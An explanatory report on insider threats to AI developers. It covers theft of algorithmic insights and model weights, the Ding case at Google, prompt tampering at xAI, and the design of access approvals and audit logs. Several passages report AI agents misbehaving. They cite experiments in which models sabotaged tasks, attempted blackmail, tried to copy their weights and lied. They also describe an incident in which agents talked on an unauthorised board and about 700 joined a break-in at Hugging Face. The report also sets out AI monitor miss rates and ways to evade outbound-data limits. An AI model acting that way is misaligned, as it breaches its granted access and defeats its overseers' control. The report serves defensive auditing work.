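*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), explains that developers have to share many techniques widely among engineers and technical staff to use them. The risk of a leak generally grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with a technique. Some of that work takes place in homes, shared offices and conference venues, where physical security is weaker.

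Contractors make an audit harder because another company employs them. That company holds their personnel records, so the developer may not learn promptly that a contractor has left or moved to other work. A contractor may also have a legitimate reason to work for a competitor.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's research on this subject began with weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues catalogued attack vectors, which are the individual techniques a thief might use. They also sorted attackers into five categories by what they can spend on one operation:

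| Category | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | professional opportunists | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but much more access |
| 4 | leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
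| 5 | the most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each category has a matching security level. A developer at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in category 3. For level 5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most category 5 operations.

RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. The defences only partly overlap, so a company that has spent enough to keep out a criminal syndicate may still be vulnerable to its own senior researchers.

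An employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service has an insider's access and a state's resources, so level 3 may not be enough. Anthropic's ASL-3 safety standard has a similar limit. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company said that sophisticated insiders remained outside the standard's scope because defending against them would take more security than it had achieved.

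RAND's 2026 report applies the same framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, six of which are new. Seven of the 44 involve exploiting people: bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, pressuring the organisation, learning from former employees, and drawing information out of staff in conversation.

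The experts at RAND's May 2025 workshop consistently gave this group the highest priority. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees. Only 20 experts took part, and they judged what is feasible, not how often such thefts happen.

Some training methods can be described in a few sentences, which makes them much easier to steal than a set of weights. Stolen weights let the thief run one model immediately, while a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

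RAND's central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that people can reach only what their work requires. This would also help auditors. If only twelve people may read a design document, reconciliation would find anyone else who reads it, which it can't do when every researcher has permission. However, compartmentalisation stops researchers from borrowing freely from each other's work. At levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

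### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the chips, the software and the models they supported. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and an account of his trial in The Wire China give this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins to upload confidential files to a personal account |
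| June 2022 | a Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| 2 May 2023 | the uploads to that account end |
| 24 November 2023 | he presents his own start-up to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | he uploads more files to a second account, and Google detects this |
| 8 December 2023 | he signs a statement that he has deleted them, and Google closes the case |
| 26 December 2023 | he resigns |
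| 28–29 December 2023 | an outsider tells Google about the presentation, and Google finds the earlier uploads |

Google took about 19 months to discover the first upload, and did so only because of an outside tip. The US Department of Justice later put the total at more than 1,000 files.

Investigators found the evidence in Google's logs once they examined Ding's past activity. Google's security staff explained at the trial why they had not noticed it earlier. Every day, the company's logs captured about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded 6 million events. A detector that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of those events would produce 6,000 false alerts a day. Ding had also copied the material in a way that removed details the software relied on.

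Google had another chance to find Ding's earlier uploads when it detected the December ones. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. The investigator had him sign the statement and closed the case, so Google had only Ding's word about why he took the files and whether he had deleted them. A search for earlier uploads could have found the other files three weeks sooner.

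Google also held two contradictory records of Ding's location. While Ding was in China, where he took the investigator's call, an intern scanned his badge at the office in California. According to the indictment, Google's software would raise an alert if an employee's badge and network address were in different places. The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees quite commonly scanned badges for colleagues after Google told staff to return to the office. If so, such alerts might often have had an innocent explanation.

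A routine check when Ding resigned could have missed most of what he took. The main uploads had ended almost eight months earlier, so a review of his last 90 days would have found only the December files. The US Department of Justice alleges that an Apple engineer resigned more than four months after accepting a job with a company developing self-driving cars. It also alleges that Apple reviewed the logs of its confidential databases in about May 2018, after his last day in April.

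A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence did not prove Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

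Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The charges in the original indictment covered designs for chips and for the software that makes thousands of chips work together, not model weights. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. The harm to Google is therefore uncertain.

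The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding had also publicly advertised his experience at Google. A more careful insider might have escaped detection for longer, or altogether.

Ding could also have taken some of Google's methods without copying anything. In August 2022, his Chinese business partner asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was once they had left the job. An access log can help enforce the confidentiality of documents, but it cannot show what a former employee remembers and tells a new employer.

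### Cases at xAI and two leaks of weights

In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he took confidential files about its technology after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. The company also claimed that Li admitted taking some files and that it later found others he had not mentioned. If so, his account was incomplete, as Ding's was. News reports of the suit described trade secrets connected with Grok but did not say that they included model weights.

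Two other incidents at xAI involved Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot receives with each user's message. In February 2025, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that bypassed its review process. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

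Both changes involved only a few lines of text and left Grok's weights untouched, yet they altered what a widely used product told the public. Users noticed them because the effects were obvious, but they might never notice a prompt that slightly favoured one company's products. An auditor could find such a change by comparing the live prompt with the last approved version, which is a simple form of reconciliation.

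Weights have leaked through outsiders who had been given access by the developer. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. The developer's own access log would probably have shown little in either case, because the copies had already left its systems with permission.

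### Recruitment by a state

The courts did not find that Ding worked for a government. The clearest precedent of an insider doing so comes from Twitter, where US prosecutors charged two former employees in 2019 with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. According to the criminal complaint, both looked up private information about users who had criticised the Saudi government. Alzabarah allegedly accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, though his job gave him no reason to.

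Prosecutors said Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other offences. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in December 2015. He has not stood trial, so the claims about him remain allegations.

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah. If so, Twitter, like Google, learned about its insider from someone outside the company. Counting the accounts each engineer looked up would probably have exposed him much earlier, but it would miss a recruit in customer support who looked up one dissident a week.

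A state that wanted information about dissidents could recruit someone at an AI developer in the same way. Users' conversations might reveal more than the e-mail addresses, phone numbers and network addresses that Twitter held, because people discuss their health, work and politics with chatbots. The recruit would need permission to look up conversations, but not access to a model's weights.

### AI agents as insiders

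Software agents can misuse access too. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat AI models used in sensitive work as insiders. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They wrote for the US government, but much of their argument also applies to AI developers.

The argument starts from the government's definition of insider risk, under which an insider has authorised access and could do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Because the definition does not require malice, it can be applied to an AI model without settling whether the model has intentions.

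Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models satisfy both elements. The US military has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights and covertly gained access to restricted tools. Some have lied about what they did. Models also make ordinary mistakes, which could disclose secrets.

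Most rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in realistic conditions before giving them access, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the harm if testing and monitoring fail.

The researchers acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in real use. The experiments show that models can do these things, but not how often they would. That capability is still a good reason to keep records of what agents do, since auditors keep records of staff without assuming that most are dishonest.

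Their claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff goes too far, because several ordinary controls on staff work differently with agents:

- **Independence.** Two employees usually have different motives and make different mistakes. Two copies of one model may fail in the same way, so separation of duties gives less protection if one copy approves another's requests.
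- **Deterrence.** A warning e-mail stopped most hospital employees from reopening a record, and the FBI's penalties rely on staff wanting to keep their access. Nobody has shown that an agent would respond to either in the same way.
- **Vetting.** An employer can check a person's past but can't repeat the same temptation a thousand times. A developer can do this with a model, although Delaney and colleagues warn that a model might behave well only during tests.
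- **Outside control.** An outsider may be able to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. A person can also fall for a trick, but would rarely obey an order on a web page.

An agent may also disclose information without breaking into anything. Suppose a coding assistant is allowed to read all of a developer's code, and Tamm is allowed to use the assistant but not to see the code for a secret project. If she asks a general question and the assistant answers with part of the secret code, both have used access they were entitled to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about leaks of this kind. To find such leaks, an auditor has to compare what the assistant read with what the person asking was allowed to see.

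### Recording whom an agent acts for

Suppose Tamm gives the slow training run to an agent instead of investigating it herself. The agent starts a helper to compare the run's records with those of an earlier run. The developer could store this approval record for each of them:

| Field | Agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | agent-4471 | agent-4472 |
| Started by | Tamm | agent-4471 |
| Responsible person | Tamm | Tamm |
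| Task | find out why run 88 slowed | compare run 88 with run 87 |
| May read | code and performance records for runs 87 and 88 | performance records for runs 87 and 88 |
| May change | nothing | nothing |
| Permission ends | 5 October, 18:00 | 5 October, 12:00 |

At 11:20 the helper reads a checkpoint from run 88. Tamm has permission to read checkpoints, so if the helper were using her account, the read would look like her ordinary work. Because the helper has a separate identity and a recorded scope that covers only performance records, reconciliation finds an exception. The helper may have misunderstood the task, or Tamm may have defined it too narrowly, but the auditor at least knows what to investigate.

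Each agent needs its own identity, even if fifty agents run the same model. If they shared an account, the auditor could see that one of them had read the checkpoint but not which one, and disabling the account would stop all fifty. The record should also include the model's version and the instructions the agent received, because an investigator may need them to work out why the agent acted as it did.

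Every chain of delegation has to start with a named person, however many helpers the agents create. Otherwise the auditor has nobody to ask whether the task was legitimate. Tamm would be responsible for the task she set and the access she granted, but she should not automatically take the blame for everything the helper did, since she may have been unable to foresee it.

Scope should also never grow as one agent passes work to another. Write *S*(*x*) for the set of actions that *x* may take. Then:

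*S*(helper) ⊆ *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(Tamm)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. A program can check this rule whenever an agent starts a helper, and block any helper that requests more access than the agent has. Without the rule, Tamm could reach the secret project by having her agent start a helper with wider access than her own.

Finally, the logs have to be searchable even when they are very large. If 200 agents each made one request every five seconds, they would produce almost 3.5 million entries a day. Investigators would need to search by agent, person, task and item to quickly list, for example, every checkpoint that any of Tamm's agents read in October. They would also need software to pick out suspicious entries. If that software is an AI model, Delaney and colleagues want developers to report what share of known bad behaviour it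 catches and how often it raises false alarms.

The systems that the agent accesses should also keep their own records where the agent cannot edit them, because the agent's log may be incomplete. Controls specific to weights, such as limits on copying, would add another barrier.

### What logs showed after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. Investigators could establish the following:

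- about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised;
- they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files;
- about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Investigators can count the agents that took part only if records distinguish one agent from another. If the records had identified only "an OpenAI agent", nobody could have told whether the attack involved one agent or hundreds. More than half of the agents joined in, which also illustrates the problem with assuming that agents act independently. They may have joined because they were alike, because they influenced each other, or both.

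METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators more material on motive than they usually have in cases of human misconduct. But that reasoning is not always a reliable account of why a model acted, so an auditor should compare it with other evidence, as with the written justification for a database search.

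The logs were more useful for explaining the attack than for stopping it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

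## How do AI developers control and record access to model weights?

Stolen model weights cannot be recalled, so the leading AI developers say they use controls to block or slow improper copying, as well as records to detect it. Most public information about these controls comes from the companies' own documents, which omit details that might help a thief, so outsiders can often learn that a control exists but seldom how well it works.

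### The controls Anthropic describes

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report from April on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, lists ten security controls. These bear most directly on staff who want to reach weights:

- A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights.
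- Network limits restrict how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to a location outside the company's perimeter.
- A central system collects security logs, and software searches them for anomalies.

Several of these controls work better against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password than against the employee. An authorised employee can log in again each hour from an approved laptop. The main obstacles to a dishonest employee are the second approver, the limits on where data can go and the central log.

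The second approver separates duties, which NSA managers said in 2006 they did not have the staff to do. Anthropic does not publish how often its approvers refuse requests, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

In October 2024, Anthropic described a fuller process in a non-binding plan, which is still on the page where it records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who wanted access to weights would have to confirm the request with a hardware key, give a justification and get a colleague's approval. The permission would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Staff would also monitor access to weights manually, with recurring automated checks.

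The plan included planting fake model weights as a trap. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake checkpoint, so almost any read of one deserves investigation. Fake checkpoints largely avoid the false alarms that overwhelm reviewers of ordinary logs, but they catch only a thief who does not know which checkpoints are real.

The April 2026 list includes the second approver and the central log, but not the written justification, the manual monitoring or the fake weights. All three may still be in use, and a company has good reason not to disclose that it uses fake weights as traps. The justification matters most to an auditor, because without it the approval record doesn't include a purpose the auditor can test.

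### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In early August 2026, OpenAI first said that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had begun to isolate risky workloads from the internet and from each other. The company had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time instead of for one task. It was still improving how it collected and monitored security logs.

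Most of these changes responded to the Hugging Face attack, so they are designed to contain AI models rather than supervise staff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes hardened training systems but does not specify who may access the weights. Neither document mentions requiring a second person's approval or limiting outbound data to protect the weights.

In a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to stored weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time, and that outbound traffic could go only to listed addresses. OpenAI also said it was vital in some cases to allow exceptions to its rules, as long as other controls compensated for them. Allowing exceptions is sensible in research, but an auditor needs a record of each one to tell it from a violation.

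Google DeepMind has published less about specific controls. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well a developer should protect a model with a given dangerous capability. In 2025 the company described a team that continuously supervises access. Such a team could review every access to a checkpoint or only the alerts that software raises, and it would catch very different things depending on which it reviewed.

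The developers' statements can be sorted as follows:

| Developer | Describes as in force | Plans or is introducing | Does not specify in these documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | second employee's approval, hourly login, outbound limits, central logging | central records of all critical development work, analysed by AI; broader hardening | number of people with access, size of the outbound limit, refusal rate |
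| OpenAI | isolated workloads, fewer standing privileges; in 2024, approval by several people and expiring access | better security logging, stronger protection and encryption of weights | whether the 2024 rules still apply, who may reach weights, any daily outbound limit |
| Google DeepMind | a team that continuously supervises access (2025) | security that rises with a model's capabilities | approval, time limits and outbound limits for individual staff |

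A control that a company says is in force may not apply everywhere. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety filters that it had not noticed earlier. The post adds that the company's after-the-fact monitoring of AI use does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computer clusters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists another disclosure from the same Anthropic document, an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

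### Anthropic's plan to record everything

Anthropic wants to close such gaps by reaching what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. Its public safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development work. AI would analyse these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. A separate goal, with a target date of 1 July 2027, is to harden the company's internal systems against attempts to compromise weights or training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not "hard commitments".

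The roadmap also calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the July target for hardening would be too late if this happened that early.

The company's existing monitoring of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how an AI reviewer might perform. One monitor flagged between 0.3 and 1 per cent of internal traffic, depending on its version. A second stage discarded 95 per cent of those flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. When staff planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four.

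With only five cases, a result of four out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The system also failed to pass on two real incidents in which the model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on a few high-risk kinds of behaviour.

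OpenAI has a comparable system for its own models. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Neither company has published figures like these for its monitoring of human staff.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Before May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. The revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4.

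The April 2026 report keeps this exclusion and one for state attackers who can use methods such as chains of previously unknown software flaws. It gives the same reason as the February risk report, which is that stopping the excluded attackers would require extra investment in security.

In the April report, a "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. The term refers to access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the payroll office without such access would not qualify.

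This makes the exclusion broader than it sounds. Anthropic does not claim protection against most of the people who need a second employee's approval to reach weights. The definition is also not limited to Anthropic's own employees. It could cover technicians at a cloud company that runs the machines, and that company may have its own AI models to improve. The definition refers to insiders with "persistent" access, although the 2024 plan was to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. The two phrases may describe different permissions, but the wording leaves it unclear whether Anthropic has carried out that part of the plan.

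Critics could also object that Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. The company described the revision as minor, but whether a standard meant to prevent the theft of weights covers people who already have access to them is not a minor question.

The exclusion has some merit. Stopping a determined engineer who needs the weights for his work is very hard, and admitting this is better than claiming a protection that does not exist. The controls still apply to the excluded people. The second approver can refuse their requests, and the outbound limit slows their copying as much as anyone else's.

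A narrower exclusion would be more informative. Many engineers need to run weights on an approved machine, but far fewer need to copy them to a new one or work with them without leaving a log. Anthropic could exclude only the smaller group and claim protection against the rest. An auditor would then know whom the controls should protect against, and could check how many people had the wider permission.

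Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Its policy is that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require internal rules, compartmentalisation and monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But it will not commit to this alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

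That argument is more convincing for compartmentalisation, which slows research, than for reviewing access logs. Checking who copied a checkpoint takes some staff time and computing power, but a company could do it without falling far behind its rivals.

Companies also have to decide which staff may know how the monitoring works. Anthropic removed some text from the public versions of the April report and of its February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, but made the full text of both available to its technical employees. This lets more people find mistakes in the company's reasoning, but it also gives many of the people being monitored access to the redacted details.

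### Matching approvals with reads of a checkpoint

A developer can reconcile access to weights much as Dunne's agency reconciled searches. The approval has to name the checkpoint, the purpose, the person or computing job, the machine and the period. The log has to record every read, copy and decryption, with the amount of data sent out.

Suppose Tamm's company has three approvals in force on Monday 12 October. Lund, a security officer who cannot read weights herself, granted all of them.

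| Approval | Checkpoint | Purpose | Person or job | Machine | Period | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 88-C | find out why run 88 slowed | Tamm | node 12 | 09:00–13:00 | read |
| W2 | 87-F | safety test | job test-310, started by Idris | nodes 30–33 | 10:00–18:00 | read, and send out up to 5 GB of results |
| W3 | 87-F | set up the staff chatbot | job serve-52, started by Varga | node 60 | 14:00–15:00 | copy and read |

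The checkpoints are encrypted, so anyone who reads one has to decrypt it first. The day's log has five entries:

| Time | Person or job | Machine | Action | Sent out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Tamm | node 12 | decrypted and read 88-C | 0 GB | matches W1 |
| 10:22 | test-310 | node 31 | decrypted and read 87-F | 1 GB | matches W2 |
| 14:05 | serve-52 | node 60 | copied 87-F | 0 GB | matches W3 |
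| 14:19 | serve-52 | node 60 | decrypted and read 87-F | 0 GB | matches W3 |
| 16:40 | test-310 | node 47 | decrypted and read 87-F | 3 GB | exception: W2 does not cover node 47 |

The last entry has the right checkpoint, job and time, and Lund is not Idris. It would therefore pass all four conditions for matching a telephone search with its approval. A match for weights needs two more. Let *l* be a log entry in which a person or job performs action *o* on machine *m*, and let approval *a* permit the actions in the set *O* on the machines in the set *M*. Then:

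weight-match(*l*, *a*) is true when match(*l*, *a*) is true, and *m* ∈ *M*, and *o* ∈ *O*

The total data sent out under approval *a*, across all its entries, must also not exceed the amount that *a* allows. Test-310 sent out 1 GB and then 3 GB, which is within its limit of 5 GB. If it had sent 3 GB each time, each transfer would have been within the limit, but the total of 6 GB would have exceeded it.

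The exception may be harmless. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, may have moved the test after node 31 broke down. The auditor can check the scheduler's records and the fault report for node 31. If they confirm this, she should still find out whether node 47 has the same outbound restrictions, and whether a decrypted copy remains on the broken machine. If Idris chose node 47 by hand, she should ask him why.

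The copy made at 14:05 matched its approval, but the auditor now has two stored copies of 87-F to track, and the log of the original store will not show who reads the one on node 60. The company needs a list of every copy, with its approval and deletion date. A nightly scan can find copies under other names by comparing the hash of each large file with the hashes of known checkpoints. A thief could evade the hash check by changing one byte, so the scan should also flag any very large file that nobody can account for.

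### Running a model without reading its file

Once serve-52 has loaded the checkpoint into memory, it can answer staff questions for weeks without opening the file again. If 400 employees send it 50,000 questions, the weight log will contain only the two entries from Monday, both under the name of the job. To find out who used the model, an auditor needs a separate request log that records the user, the model version and the safety filters in force.

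According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in an incident at Anthropic to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology.

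Nobody took any weights. Even a perfect reconciliation of Anthropic's weight log would have found nothing, because the program that served the model presumably had permission to load it. The evidence would have been in the request log, as the use of a key by people whose work did not require it. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, as Google had with Linwei Ding, and contained the access within 90 minutes.

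Conversely, an engineer who copies a checkpoint to a private drive and runs it at home would appear in the weight log but not in the request log, because she sends no requests to the company's service.

| | Weight log | Request log |
|---|---|---|
| Shows | which job or person opened, copied or decrypted the file | who sent requests to the running model |
| Would miss | a contractor who uses a stolen key | an engineer who copies the file |
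| Compare it with | approvals for the checkpoint | the user's permission and assigned work |

Most staff can do their work without direct access to model weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that didn't require it. With such tools, fewer people can take the weights, and the weight access log has fewer entries, so reviewers can examine each one more closely.

Developers are also working on ways to show which model produced a given answer. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. While doing this, it began signing all its internal traffic to and from models, attaching a cryptographic mark that exposes later changes. The company says this has already caught one harmless fault. A signed request log would be stronger evidence in an investigation than an unsigned one, though it would not show that a request had a proper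 purpose.

### Training jobs under shared accounts

A training job that runs for 100 days and saves its progress every hour produces 2,400 checkpoints, and it reads the latest one back whenever a machine fails. No approver could consider each save and read separately, so the approval has to cover the job and everything it saves.

As with AI agents, that works only if each job has its own identity. Suppose that 40 engineers can start training jobs, all of which run under one account called "train". Lund has approved Tamm's job, which reads checkpoint 88-C on nodes 1 to 500. Kerr, another engineer, starts a job of his own on node 212 and has it read 88-C as well. The log shows this:

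| Time | Account | Machine | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | train | node 211 | read 88-C |
| 11:03 | train | node 212 | read 88-C |

The first read belongs to Tamm's job and the second to Kerr's. Both match her approval because the account, checkpoint, machine and time are correct. In the matching formula, person(*u*) could be any of 40 people, so reconciliation would report no mismatches for that day.

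To fix this, the system can give every job a temporary identity that records who started the job, under which approval and with which version of the code. Kerr's job would then appear under his name, with no matching approval. The identity should expire when the job ends so that nobody can use it for something else.

The version of the code matters because a program with permission to read weights is as powerful as a person with that permission. If Tamm could change the program on her own after Lund approved the job, she could add a line that sent the weights elsewhere. This is presumably why Anthropic's 2024 plan put mandatory code review in the same item as approval by several people.

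As of April 2026, people at Anthropic reviewed the large majority of the significant code used directly to develop models or run its infrastructure, but only some of its research code. A Claude model also checked whether proposed changes did what their authors said, though this too was mainly useful for infrastructure code. Research code is harder to cover because researchers rewrite it constantly and often keep it outside the shared codebase.

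### Slowing down a copy

A limit on outbound data gives reviewers time to notice a copy before it is complete. For example, if a checkpoint is 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) and each account can send out at most 10 GB a day, copying the checkpoint through one account takes at least 100 days.

If the thief began on 1 March, he would have sent at most 460 GB by the time an auditor reviewed the traffic on 15 April. Part of a checkpoint is also far less useful to a thief than part of a database, because a model missing half its weights will generally not work, while half of a hospital's records still exposes half the patients. An auditor who discovers the copying before it finishes can therefore still prevent most of the harm.

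This depends on adding up small transfers. If the monitoring software raises an alert only when someone sends more than 1 GB at once, the thief can send 0.9 GB eleven times a day, stay below both the alert threshold and the daily cap, and finish in just over 101 days. The log would contain more than 1,100 transfers, none suspicious on its own. An alert for anyone who sent more than 20 GB in 30 days would trigger on the third day.

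In general, if the copy has size *S*, each account can send *c* a day, and the thief controls *k* accounts:

days needed = *S* / (*k* × *c*)

The thief can shorten the time by making the copy smaller or using more accounts:

| Method | Days to send the model |
|---|---|
| one account, at the cap of 10 GB a day | 100 |
| one account, after storing each weight in half the space | 50 |
| 20 accounts belonging to his AI agents, each at the cap | 5 |
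| one account, staying below 20 GB in any 30 days | 1,500 |

Storing each weight in less space makes a model slightly less accurate, but the thief may not mind. Using agents is the more serious problem, since an engineer may run dozens of them. The cap and the running total should therefore apply to each responsible person and all their agents combined, and the whole environment should have its own limit. As the last row shows, a thief who stays below the running-total limit needs just over four years to copy the weights, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

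A limit on outbound data would flag ordinary work if it were set too low. Researchers send out test results and charts, and a public service sends out answers to its users. At 5 kilobytes each, 2 million answers would use up a 10 GB limit. A low limit is easier to set if the machines that store weights are separate from those that send answers to users.

Anthropic says its transfer limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but it does not give the rate or say whether it adds up transfers over weeks. The limits also do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of a data centre. In October 2026, the company added the physical security of data centres to its hardening goal, as it was building more of its own. Anyone who can raise the limits should not also be able to read the weights; otherwise, one person could remove the delay and copy them.

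### Staff who read users' conversations

Outbound limits give almost no protection to stored conversations. If a conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, a daily cap of 10 GB would allow a million to leave each day. A support worker who looks up a former partner may not need to send anything out, because she can read the conversation on her screen. Protecting conversations therefore requires controls on who opens each one and why.

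In 2025 the three developers gave users different accounts of this:

| Developer | Who may read conversations, and on what grounds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | authorised staff and contractors, to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models unless the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | no staff by default; designated staff if the user shares a conversation as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage rules |
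| Google | human reviewers, some from outside companies, who read a selection of Gemini conversations to improve its products |

OpenAI also told users that it monitored and logged all access to their content. This is the most useful of these statements for an auditor, but the company did not say how many accesses it reviewed or how many it found improper.

Support and abuse investigations are easier to test than the other grounds for access, because a program can look for a request from the user, or for a complaint or automatic flag made before the worker opened the conversation. The worker must not be able to create the flag herself.

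It is much harder to test whether someone read a conversation to improve the model, because almost any conversation could serve that purpose. A reviewer who reads her neighbour's messages could truthfully say that she also rated the answers. The safest approach is for software to pick conversations at random and remove users' names before a reviewer sees them. Reviewers then don't need to search, so any search by name from a reviewer's account is an exception.

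Anthropic's goal of recording all critical development work does not mention staff who read conversations, but another of its goals could affect them. By 1 January 2027, the company wants a system that can investigate attempts to misuse its models, such as for espionage, with little or no human involvement. The system would look for patterns across many users and interactions, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.

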